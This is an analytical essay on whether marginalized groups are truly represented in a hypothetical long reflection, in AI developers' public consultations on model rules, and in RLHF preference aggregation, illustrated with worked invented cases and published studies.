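Ord makes the long reflection the second of three phases. In the first, humanity brings the risk of destroying itself under control, and in the third it carries out what it has decided. *The Precipice* describes the goal as a "final answer" about the best kind of future, according to passages quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), a personal blog post. If people can't agree, Ord would accept the best available compromise, and in a note he considers dividing the galaxies among rival worldviews. He guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on the process.

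Ord explained in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), that by "we" he means humanity imagined as a single agent. Arden Koehler asked him whether the reflection might just look like politics. Ord agreed that this was a serious challenge. He wants a result that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than one that reflects who holds power when the fighting stops. He also found it encouraging that moral philosophers, authors and public intellectuals, who are indeed the participants so far, have already begun the conversation and that nobody is fighting over it yet.

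*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical essay, quotes MacAskill imagining 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. In passages it quotes from his book, he favors cultural diversity and fairly free migration, and wants to discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power. He also wants to prevent any one culture from growing strong enough to conquer the rest, which might require limiting countries' populations. These rules would protect cultures from one another, but they wouldn't stop a culture's best-placed members from speaking for everyone in it.

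MacAskill has since described the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. His *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, the research group where he works, uses "viatopia" for any intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future. He wants better arguments to win out over time, but he doesn't specify who should be arguing. He promised later essays on what viatopia would look like in practice. By late November 2026, Forethought's *William MacAskill* page listed no later article with the word in its title.

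Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives a reason for involving many people. They doubt that most people would agree on what is good, even with superintelligent advisers. They have more hope that some minority, perhaps a very small one, would get it right and could bargain with everyone else. If only a few people hold power, that minority is less likely to be among them. But this argument calls for a wide range of moral views, which an assembly made up entirely of professors could have.

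### What the critics object to

*Reading List Preview* comes closest to raising a worry about capture. The blogger expects a long reflection to attract people who value reflection, and suspects they would lose sympathy for anyone who still disagreed, believing that person hadn't reflected enough. Ord compares the reflection to the Renaissance, but the blogger points out that most people alive during the Renaissance took no part in it.

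Other critics worry more about the power needed to hold a reflection at all. The economist Robin Hanson, in an excerpt reprinted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, argues that small local choices often add up to irreversible change within decades, and that preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war. The EA Forum's reference entry *Long reflection* also credits Hanson and Felix Stocker with the objection that setting up the reflection would require making some of the decisions it was supposed to make.

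Critics have made similar complaints about longtermism, the broader view that the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Gregory and Maheshwari object to institutions that voters can't abolish and that claim legitimacy from representing people who don't exist yet. In *Democratising Risk*, two critics of research on existential risk recall that colleagues heavily contested their case for democracy but accepted less political ideas on much thinner evidence.

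None of these criticisms draws on Táíwò. Applying his argument to the long reflection therefore means working through an invented case.

### Twenty seats for 1.6 billion people

Suppose a global assembly of 500 delegates runs the reflection and reserves 100 seats for marginalized groups. Twenty of those seats go to people in inadequate housing, who number 1.6 billion according to Táíwò's book.

The seats guarantee that somebody from the group will attend, but a delegate has to leave home for years, read long documents, and probably speak one of a few working languages. If the best-placed tenth of the group is nine times as likely as the rest to meet these requirements, it will hold about half of the twenty seats. It would also hold about half of two hundred, so adding seats would give the group more say without making its delegates more typical of it.

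This is selection, and a lottery would reduce it, but people can decline an invitation. If the well placed are 10% of those invited, and 60% of them accept while only 10% of the others are able to, the well placed will still hold 40% of the seats. Selection can also be strategic. A government that bulldozes settlements has a reason to nominate residents who won't bring up the demolitions.

Suppose the lottery works, and one seat goes to Nasreen, who sells vegetables in a settlement that the police have cleared twice. She tells the assembly that the police came at night, that she lost her stove, and that her neighbors have stopped lending to one another because nobody knows who will still be there next month. An interpreter puts this into English, a clerk summarizes it, and a committee files the summary under "insecure tenure." That heading covers the police and the stove but leaves out the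 lending, which may be the most useful thing she said to people trying to work out what makes a society good.

Suppose that at each of these three stages, a point the staff already have a term for survives 90% of the time, and an unfamiliar point survives 60% of the time. About 73% of the familiar points will reach the final report, but only 22% of the unfamiliar ones. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it resembles a selection effect, except that it filters what people say instead of who gets to say it. The filtering persists because the staff don't answer to Nasreen, who may never see the report and couldn't reject it if she did. She can't rely on the better argument winning if the staff mistake an unfamiliar argument for a weak one.

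The agenda offers more room for strategy. Suppose the delegates must choose between housing on Earth, settling space, and a fund for later generations, and their preferences are as follows:

| Share of delegates | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Housing | Space | Fund |
| 33% | Space | Fund | Housing |
| 32% | Fund | Housing | Space |

In two-way votes, housing beats space by 67 to 33, space beats the fund by 68 to 32, and the fund beats housing by 65 to 35. A chair who wants housing can hold the vote between space and the fund first, then put the winner, space, up against housing. A chair who wants the fund can start with housing against space. Nasreen's vote counts as much as anyone's in both cases, but the chair determines the winner by choosing the order of the votes.

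Agendas can also go wrong without any scheming, as they did when officers in Strolovitch's survey sincerely thought of their worse-off members' issues as narrow. Nasreen might have put drains first on this agenda, but before she arrived somebody had already settled its largest item by deciding that humanity should spend centuries on the question of its best future.

### Ten years later

By her tenth year, Nasreen has a salary, an apartment with a door that locks, and friends who discuss population ethics at dinner. Suppose each year of service brings a 5% chance that she stops sharing her neighbors' view on any given question. She would still share it on about 60% of questions after ten years and about 21% after thirty.

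The lottery picked a typical resident, so selection didn't cause Nasreen's views to drift, and she need not be acting strategically. Some of the drift may come from pressure to fit in. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that outward conformity often changes what people believe. Their example is the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, when the church was under heavy pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Nasreen's drift does damage because her neighbors can't hold her accountable by replacing her with someone who still sees things as they do.

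But a reflection in which nobody changed their mind would be pointless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral views to walkers who set out from the same spot and must still be close together after ten meters, but could be anywhere after a hundred miles. Nasreen has spent a decade reflecting while her neighbors have been selling vegetables. She may have learned something they would also accept if they had time to reflect, or she may have absorbed the outlook of the people she eats with. Her neighbors in the settlement would find it hard to tell which.

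The assembly also can't count on Nasreen's neighbors to want the results of its reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the most common attitude today would be to dismiss reflection on what is good as senseless, to expect it to leave one's views unchanged, or to see one's idealized reflective self as undesirably alien. People who wouldn't follow their own reflective selves have little reason to follow a delegate's. A trade union avoids this problem because its negotiator is supposed to bring back what the members already want, whereas Nasreen's job is partly to find out whether her neighbors should want something else.

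### Would more time fix it?

A defender of the long reflection can answer that none of this has to be right the first time. The committee lost the point about lending, but later delegates would have centuries to notice the omission and correct it.

Ord's own reasoning about extinction suggests that a longer reflection, though it allows more corrections, also gives people more chances to end the correcting. In the interview he points out that a species facing a 1% risk of extinction every century would have almost no chance of lasting 2,000 centuries. The same arithmetic applies to capture if some captures are permanent, for example because the winners rewrite the rules for choosing delegates. If the chance of a permanent capture is 1% in each decade, the assembly has a 90% chance of getting through its first century without one, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through MacAskill's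 10,000 years.

The reply can still succeed if the risk of capture falls quickly. If it starts at 1% per decade and halves every decade, the total risk stays below 2% however long the reflection lasts. So the defender needs institutions that get harder to capture as they age, which doesn't happen just because time passes.

The assembly also needs people who can correct it. Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute much past progress against discrimination to groups that stood up for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes. But they expect human labor to lose its economic value once advanced AI can do the work, and a strike puts no pressure on anyone if nobody needs the strikers' labor. Excluded groups might then have less power to correct the assembly than they had to correct earlier governments. Animals and future people can't testify or protest at all. Ord suggested to Andy Fitch that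 legislatures could reserve seats for ombudspersons representing future generations, with ways of holding them to account, though someone other than future generations would have to do so.

### If nobody were poor

On the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *William MacAskill*, MacAskill describes the long reflection as a period after scarcity, when humanity no longer has today's urgent problems. That would remove some of the barriers that keep people from taking part. In the earlier example, three filters each favor the well placed five to one, so a well-placed tenth of a group fills 93% of the group's seats. If wealth and security removed two of those filters, that share would drop to 36%.

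Even if everyone were rich, people would still differ in education, connections and talent for committee work, and these differences might still filter who takes part. Wealth also doesn't necessarily make those at the top more generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of the income their fortunes could earn.

Ord's first phase makes humanity secure, but a secure world can still be very unequal. If the long reflection began before wealth had spread, the people who were already rich would design it.

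*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* interprets the plan as implying little or no economic growth, though it concedes that MacAskill may not intend this. Without growth, people can gain mainly by taking from others, so they put their effort into political maneuvering, in which moral appeals are effective. If that is right, people would have more to gain from claiming to speak for a marginalized group during the long reflection, when the honesty of such claims would matter most.

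Suppose instead that everything goes well and nobody is poor. After eighty years, hardly anyone in the assembly will remember living in a settlement. A reader commenting on the same essay adds that people often form their values in response to urgent causes, and that a safe world would offer few. Standpoint theorists would have particular reason to worry, since on the classical view a standpoint comes from shared inquiry or struggle. The loss would matter because the assembly will be designing new societies, which could bring back old injustices, and people who had experienced those injustices would probably be quickest to recognize them in a plan.

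### Asking everybody

With 10 billion people taking part, the assembly could do without delegates, which would remove the question of who gets to be one. Bright's hypothetical majority would then be an actual one.

A long reflection would still need clerks. If each of 10 billion people spoke for one minute, a single listener would need about 19,000 years to hear them all, nearly twice the length of the reflection. Many listeners could share the work, but none would hear everyone, so a person or an AI system would have to summarize. That summary could omit Nasreen's remark about lending as easily as the committee's did.

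People also answer differently depending on how they are asked. According to a chapter published by FDSD, a British democracy and sustainability charity, people rarely take a long view in everyday decisions, but engagement designed to turn their attention to the future is a very different context. A quick poll and a month of discussion could therefore produce different majorities from the same population. The month of discussion is surely better suited to a long reflection, but it gives whoever plans it a good deal of influence.

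Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly, and they would rather see groups bargain. Ord's idea of dividing the galaxies is a bargain of this kind. But Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the result of any bargain depends on what each side would have without one. Suppose two groups are dividing 100 galaxies and split equally whatever they gain by agreeing. If neither would get anything otherwise, each ends up with 50. If the first could seize 40 on its own and the second none, the split is 70 to 30. People in inadequate housing would be like the second group, with very little to fall back on if there were no agreement.

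### A verdict that can't be undone

Wiblin reports, in the summary of a 2026 interview, MacAskill's view that locking in today's best guesses risks permanent errors that nobody can yet see. Capture is likely to produce such errors because the people best placed to correct them benefit from them.

A captured decision also does more harm if it is permanent. Ord told Fitch that humanity has about a million years left if it lasts as long as a typical species. If the decision does the same harm each year and a later assembly reverses it after 20 years, the total harm is one fifty-thousandth of what it would be over a million years. So a 1 in 50,000 chance of making the mistake permanent is as bad, in expectation, as making it for certain and correcting it after 20 years.

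Permanent capture may be less alarming than it sounds. If capture reduced the possible benefit by half a percent each year, roughly what ending it would have added to the Indonesian programs, permanent capture would still reduce the future's possible value by only half a percent. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of that value. If they are right, a small bias in the reflection's verdict could mean a far larger share is lost than in a rice program.

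An irreversible verdict also gives people more reason to capture the assembly, since they would only have to win once. A delegate who betrayed her group in an ordinary session could lose her seat, but that threat may not deter her in the final vote of a long reflection, because the assembly may not sit again. A donor has the same problem with the last payment to a village leader, since the donor can't withhold further money if he misuses it.

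Ord's definitions support treating capture as an emergency. He counts it as an existential catastrophe if a few people live well by oppressing everyone else and lock that arrangement in, but not if humanity follows a bad path it could still leave. Capture of the reflection could, at its worst, produce such a lock-in. Preventing it would then belong to his first phase, so humanity couldn't put off setting the rules for choosing delegates until the second.

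### Comparing the remedies

No remedy works on every cause of capture:

| Remedy | Selection | Strategy | Lack of accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with a new lottery each term | Helps, though people can still decline | May move power to permanent staff | Little effect |
| Recall | Little effect | Helps if the group can see what delegates do | Strong effect |
| Direct polling | Strong effect | Little effect if insiders write the questions | Exposes a bad delegate but can't remove her |
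| Reversible decisions | No effect | Makes winning less valuable | Keeps later penalties possible |

Rotating delegates would reduce drift. With the same 5% annual chance of drifting, a delegate who serves four years shares her neighbors' views on 93% of questions, averaged over her term, compared with 52% for one who serves thirty. But while a new delegate learns how the assembly works, the clerks who already know would gain influence over her. Rotating the clerks as well would help, though they would be somewhat less competent.

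Recall would be less democratic at this scale than it sounds. With twenty delegates for 1.6 billion people, each would represent 80 million, so a recall that required signatures from 10% of them would need 8 million. Nasreen's neighbors couldn't collect that many, but a developers' association that disliked her speeches about evictions might. A better version would draw a few hundred residents by lot each year, pay them to question her, and let them vote on whether she stays. They might still keep a bad delegate if she were their only link to the assembly, as the villagers kept their schoolteacher.

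Polls would work better as a check on delegates than as a replacement for them. If Nasreen supports a plan that 80% of people in inadequate housing reject, she should have to explain why, first to them and then to the assembly. She may have a good answer. Requiring an explanation would make the disagreement public, though it wouldn't settle whether she has learned something or been captured.

I would put reversible decisions first, because the other remedies are useless once a mistake is permanent. For example, major decisions could lapse unless a newly chosen assembly renews them. Suppose each assembly has a 20% chance of being captured, and three in a row must approve something before it becomes permanent. If the captures are independent, the chance that all three are captured is 0.8%, but if the same filters choose every assembly, it could be close to 20%. So the later assemblies should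 use different methods of selection, not just different people.

Reversibility also has drawbacks. Someone would have to stop people from taking irreversible steps in the meantime, which brings back Hanson's worry about intrusive coordination, and whoever had that power would be worth capturing. MacAskill also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, but a stable arrangement is harder to repair if the wrong people designed it. Delay also favors people who are already comfortable. But very little of what Nasreen's neighbors are waiting for is irreversible, so the assembly could pay for their drains in its first year without deciding anything about the galaxies.

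## Who speaks for marginalized groups when AI developers consult the public?

AI companies already ask members of the public how their models should behave, though nobody has convened Nasreen's assembly. Researchers who build smaller systems, such as a service that routes donated food, also consult the people those systems will affect. Both practices are called participatory AI. Like the college, the people who run these consultations must decide whom to call, and those on smaller projects often call someone they know.

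### Finding somebody to ask

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 37 AI projects recruited participants and interviewed five researchers with recruiting experience. The researchers usually started the search themselves, most often through an organization such as a nonprofit or an advocacy group. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts.

Strangers were harder to reach. One interviewee said a close colleague had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without getting a single collaboration. Another interviewee kept making cold calls because relying on existing contacts meant "talking to the same people with the same interests." This interviewee also thought that some groups refuse because they distrust universities, sometimes with good reason.

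A partner organization also needs staff to spare. One interviewee had found it promising to approach a nonprofit's director of advocacy, since an organization with such a post probably has time to collaborate. That is sensible, but a small tenants' group that meets in a member's home has no such post. To be consulted this way, a person must belong to a well-staffed organization and be put forward by it, and both requirements probably favor a community's better-placed members.

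Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Kim and colleagues found their interviewees by contacting ten researchers they already knew of, and they acknowledge that their networks biased the selection.

### Stand-ins and go-betweens

Some developers never speak to the affected people. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80. Some leads asked teachers to speak as children would, and one team working on a health counseling bot used actors trained to play patients. An interviewee in industry consulted colleagues who shared a background with the intended users, but granted that people who work at a technology company might be "strange in different ways."

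Delgado and colleagues use the term "mistaken identity" for the risk that a developer assumes one person can voice the preferences of others who share her job or background, as Helen did with Táíwò. The risk is greater because the people chosen are often not the more marginalized members of the group. A colleague is an especially doubtful choice, since she may hesitate to tell her employer that it shouldn't build the product.

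The other risk is bias introduced by intermediaries. Many projects relied on specialists in user experience, who study how people use technology, to help decide who took part and how, and to explain participants and engineers to each other. One interviewee reported having hardly spoken to the participants, while the specialists had talked to them a lot. This arrangement can help, because engineers and participants often lack a common vocabulary, and a good specialist can restrain an engineer's faith in technical fixes. But specialists can also amplify some voices and leave others out, as the clerks did with Nasreen's testimony.

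These projects date from 2023 or earlier, and most were small. The large AI companies have since tried to avoid relying on stand-ins by asking members of the public directly.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them partly with a "constitution," a written statement of how they should behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, to produce a constitution from public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step in unusual detail, which makes the exercise easy to criticize and learn from.

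A survey company supplied 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers relied on the company's demographic tools, so they could not match the sample by race. They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because pilots without this screen had attracted spam. They assumed the screen would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the screen probably excluded many of that 58% too, since people can have heard of ChatGPT without having both read about generative AI and discussed it recently.

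Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The researchers started it off with 21 statements. Participants added 1,127, and the researchers removed those that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275. They then ranked the statements by what Polis calls group-aware consensus. The software sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and in this case it found two. A statement's score is

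(share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

The researchers took the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was already using. That put the cutoff at about 0.72, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement. This is stricter than majority rule, since a statement with 60% support would fail, although one legal paper describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority" (*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026)).

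The score protects a minority only if its members vote alike on many statements, so that the software recognizes them as a group. Suppose a marginalized group makes up 10% of the participants, and its members are spread evenly between the two opinion groups:

| Marginalized members who agree | Everyone else who agrees | Score | Enters the constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Yes |
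| 100% | 80% | 0.67 | No |
| 0% | 95% | 0.73 | Yes |

In the last row, a rule passes although every member of the marginalized group rejects it. If those members had formed one of the two opinion groups, the score would have been zero. In the middle row, a rule they all want fails even though 80% of everyone else supports it.

Smaller groups were barely represented. A group that makes up 1% of adults would have had about ten members in the sample. Each participant voted on about 38 statements, so on average only one or two of those ten would have voted on any given statement.

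The final constitution's 75 principles do not include the researchers' opening statement that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, or their opening statement about respecting non-Western perspectives. Anthropic's existing constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies, but everyone in the sample was American, so participants were unlikely to notice the absence of such principles.

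But the public version also includes a principle that responses should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own list did not specifically mention. Company staff had overlooked this, much as Elsabeth's college needed a survey to learn about its doors. The researchers wrote the principle by combining three statements. They then trained a model on each constitution, and the one trained on the public version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

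The researchers set the cutoff, merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for the model. They tried to limit their own influence by working independently before comparing results, and they published the data. Participants read in their own instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab." They did play a part, but Anthropic remained free to use all, some or none of the result in its products.

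Anthropic's staff still lead the writing of Claude's rules. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that in January 2026 the company moved away from a simple list of principles. The new document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists five people from the company as authors, along with several Claude models and "many other contributors." It also acknowledges outside reviewers.

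### What OpenAI did with a thousand people's rankings

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In February 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input. It published results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025).

The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English. In countries such as India and Kenya, that requirement favors people with more schooling, so even an international sample can overrepresent more advantaged people in many of the countries it covers.

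Participants ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts that OpenAI had selected, rather than reviewing the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Where they differed, either a model or a researcher drafted a change to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted, deferred or rejected it.

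OpenAI argues that reviewers have to consider risks that people judging one answer at a time can't see, such as large-scale political manipulation. This is a fair reason not to let a thousand survey respondents settle a safety question alone. But OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy, so the public has the least chance of changing the rules that override the others. The company did not check its final proposals with the participants, which it lists as a limitation of the study, along with selection bias and concerns about legitimacy.

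*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released more of what the same participants had contributed. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own. Other participants never saw the criteria they wrote, so a point that only one person had thought of could not persuade anyone else. Language models removed unusable entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers published all of these and a shorter "core" version with at most four per prompt.

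One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list includes a criterion that the answer should point out patriarchal power dynamics and possible drawbacks for women. In the core list, the answer need only mention how polygyny affects gender equality, a wording that, like the committee's heading of "insecure tenure," names the topic without stating the complaint.

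Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. In a follow-up with 982 people, it matched the crowd's overall ranking of answers as well as the full version did. This suggests that it represents the average participant well, but an average ranking can't show whether it dropped something that mattered mostly to a minority. Publishing the full list is a better safeguard, since anyone can look for what is missing.

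CoVal is a research dataset and doesn't determine what goes into the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described collective alignment as one of the feedback mechanisms the company was investing in.

### What happens when non-users are asked

The largest recent consultation is a survey that Anthropic (2026) reported in *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 or over. It recruited them from its online panel, set quotas for age, gender, race and education, and weighted the answers to match the population. Unlike an earlier Anthropic study of 81,000 Claude users, the survey included people who don't use AI. It did not reach people without internet access.

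The results give a rough idea of how much screening for familiarity with AI could skew a consultation. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried that it would displace jobs, compared with 70% of those who don't use it and 64% of the whole sample. A consultation limited to daily users would have understated the public's worry by ten percentage points.

On other questions the difference almost disappears. About 6% of Americans used AI every day at work and in private life, and they were more likely than others to be young, male, employed and college-educated. Of these heavy users, 74% thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of everyone. A skewed sample would have done little harm here, as in the security guard case. The 2023 screen required less than daily use, so it probably distorted the answers less than these figures suggest.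 Neither question is about how a chatbot should respond to users.

Survey respondents chose from lists of 17 hopes and 20 possible harms that Anthropic supplied. The survey was not designed to set any model's rules, and the company will decide what to do with the answers.

### The wrong people, or no power

Critics of these consultations often conflate the complaint that developers heard the wrong people with the complaint that the people they heard had no power. These problems can occur separately. Anthropic's survey has a fairly good sample but gives respondents no authority, while a nonprofit director who can veto a project has a great deal of authority but may be quite unlike the people her organization serves.

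The remedies also differ. If Anthropic surveyed another 50,000 people, none of them would gain a vote on Claude's constitution. If OpenAI made its participants' rankings binding, people who can't read English would still be left out, and their absence would matter more.

Critics who worry about power often cite Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 described citizen participation as a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) places typical AI practice at informing or consulting people, well below partnership. The projects Delgado and colleagues examined fit this description. Only 8 of the 80 involved participants in shaping the system's purpose. Of the 68 that collected people's preferences or values, 57 did so just once.

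*Power to the People? Opportunities and Challenges for Participatory AI* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes two projects whose participants had more control. In the first, over 400 volunteers from more than 20 countries organized themselves to build machine translation for African languages, and voted on their meeting agendas. Yet a company with more computing power could take the data they shared and keep the profits. In the second, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labeled 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to let companies have the recordings and insisted that any technology built from the data directly benefit Māori people.

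The Māori speakers could refuse because, unlike survey respondents, they held something companies wanted. But someone still has to refuse on the community's behalf, and Birhane and colleagues warn that the word "community" can hide differences in power. They add that invitations to participate never reach everyone and typically miss the worst off, who may lack the time, the literacy or the right connections.

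### Who gains from being included?

Even well-chosen participants may get little in return. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, illustrate this with an invented case based on their experience as AI researchers. Thuy, who works to preserve Vietnamese culture, helps a company label photographs so that its image generator will depict Vietnam more accurately. The company pays her once, then charges for the improved product, so her neighbors have to pay for something people like her made possible. Textbook publishers that can now generate accurate pictures may stop hiring Vietnamese consultants.

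Thuy is probably better connected than most of her neighbors, or the company would not have found her. She gets a fee and perhaps some standing, while her neighbors bear some of the risks. But the company gains much more than she does, so a critic who asked only whether Thuy was typical would overlook the largest beneficiary. Shapland and colleagues made the same complaint about research on village aid, saying that researchers study the headman and ignore the donor.

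Dalal and colleagues want developers who consult marginalized people to tell them plainly what they are likely to gain and what that depends on. They don't conclude that developers should stop consulting them. Telling participants this would be an improvement, though Thuy would still have to accept the terms or decline to take part.

### Is a poor sample better than none?

Many researchers who run these projects know their samples are poor. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees left out a whole group because including it might have added years to the study. The interviewee regretted this and said even a small, biased sample would have been better than nothing. An interviewee told Delgado and colleagues much the same about two-hour consultations.

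Consultation should first be compared with developers deciding alone. Suppose 30% of disabled users want a chatbot to simplify its answers by default, but the company's staff believe that 70% do. An unrepresentative panel puts the figure at 50%. If the staff move halfway toward the panel's figure, they will estimate 60%, which is closer to the truth. If the panel had said 90%, moving halfway would have taken them to 80%, further from the truth than their original estimate. Giving the panel more influence would improve the staff's estimate in the first case and worsen it in the second.

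The disability principle in the public constitution suggests that the first case is realistic. A thousand Americans are surely more varied than an AI company's staff, even after a screen for familiarity with AI, but it is hard to be sure that they also came closer to what marginalized people want. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. That choice is understandable, since people have so often spoken for others too freely, but it means the analysis can't show whether poorer or disabled participants wanted something different from the rest. Huang and colleagues accept that such a breakdown could help ensure that marginalized voices are adequately represented.

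Delgado and colleagues answer that some participation is worse than none. It can exploit the people who take part, strengthen whoever already dominates a community, or take the place of something better. The last danger is most relevant to large companies, which can cite their public consultations when somebody proposes outside control. Birhane and colleagues insist that exercises run by private firms cannot replace democratic politics.

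The public seems to agree that companies shouldn't decide alone. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Twenty percent trusted the federal government, and 43% trusted independent experts. But experts usually hold privileged positions themselves, and someone would have to choose them.

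## Would a model trained on representative voices still favor the well placed?

Even if an AI company consulted exactly the right people, it would still have to turn their opinions into a model's behavior, and some of those opinions could be lost in the process. Anthropic's public constitution did this with written rules. A more common method is to have people compare pairs of answers, fit a single scoring system to their choices, and train the model to produce answers that score highly.

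### From a click to a habit

A wheelchair user asks a chatbot how to spend a day in a city she doesn't know. Answer A is a lively list of sights. Answer B starts by listing the train stations with working elevators. The developer shows both answers to people called raters, who click on the one they prefer, as they do for thousands of other questions.

This is the first of three stages in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method for training chatbots to behave as people want, as *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) describes it. In the second stage, the developer fits a reward function, which is a separate model that gives any answer a single score. The usual formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

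chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores mean raters split evenly, and a gap of 0.69 means about two thirds of them prefer A. In the third stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Raters never see most of these answers.

Suppose wheelchair users are 5% of the raters and none of them prefers A, while 70% of everyone else does. Overall support for A is then

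(0.95 × 70%) + (0.05 × 0%) = 66.5%.

A wins, with a score about 0.69 higher than B's. If every wheelchair user had supported A, its support would have been 71.5% and its lead would have been 0.92. So even when wheelchair users all agree, their opinion can change the size of A's lead but not the winner.

The score also doesn't show who disagreed. If 66.5% of wheelchair users and 66.5% of everyone else had preferred A, the gap would be the same. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) traces this problem to the second stage's assumption that all raters share one underlying preference and that any disagreement is random. That assumption is reasonable when a tired rater misclicks, but not when someone prefers B because she can't use stairs.

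The third stage can then exaggerate the majority's preference. In the standard version, training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving A over B by e^(gap/β), where β is a setting that controls how closely the chatbot stays to its earlier behavior. If the odds start out even and β is 1, the trained chatbot gives A 66.5% of the time, as often as the raters would. It gives A 94% of the time if β is 0.25, and 99.9% of the time if β is 0.1. Researchers call this extreme loss of variety "preference collapse."

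### Giving the group more weight

The developer could give wheelchair users' ratings more weight. Once their share of the total weight passes about 29%, support for A drops below half. At a 30% share, support for A is 0.7 × 70%, or 49%, so the chatbot learns to mention the elevators. It doesn't matter which wheelchair users did the rating, because they all agreed.

Wheelchair users may not agree on everything. Suppose only 10% of them are well placed, but 90% of those who rate answers are. Raising the group's weight from 5% to 30% of the total raises the well-placed raters' share from 4.5% to 27% and the other raters' share from 0.5% to 3%. The well-placed raters still outweigh the others nine to one.

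Suppose the raters compare two answers about how to get around the city. One recommends accessible taxis, and the other explains which buses have ramps. Of the well-placed wheelchair users, 80% prefer the taxi answer, compared with 10% of the other wheelchair users, who can't afford taxis. Raters who don't use wheelchairs split evenly because the question doesn't affect them.

| Well-placed share of the group's raters | Group's weight | Overall support for the taxi answer |
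|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 51% |
| 90% | 30% | 57% |
| 10% | 5% | 48% |
| 10% | 30% | 40% |

Only 17% of wheelchair users prefer the taxi answer, but it still wins when the group's raters are mostly well placed, and giving those raters more weight increases its lead. Extra weight helps the bus answer only when the raters resemble the group. Special weight had the same weakness when nine of the administrator's ten advisers were well placed.

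### Who does the rating

The 90% figure is invented, but a careful attempt to recruit diverse raters shows how the pool tends to be skewed. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk with 21 models and rate the answers. They recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and set up 33 country studies so that the countries with the most active participants would not dominate. They used samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender for Britain and the United States.

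The participants still skewed White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. The two national samples had no quota for schooling or income, so they could include the right number of Black Americans even if most of them came from the better-off.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether it matters who rates the models. They had different samples of 100 Americans pick a favorite model, then measured how well that model suited other people in the study. Models picked by White samples suited the overall population slightly better than those picked by representative samples, but suited non-White people worse. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore have chosen the White sample. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the few models shown.

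This experiment compared people by gender, race and age. A test for capture would compare raters with more and less schooling within one racial group. PRISM's public data include each participant's education and employment, so other researchers could run that test.

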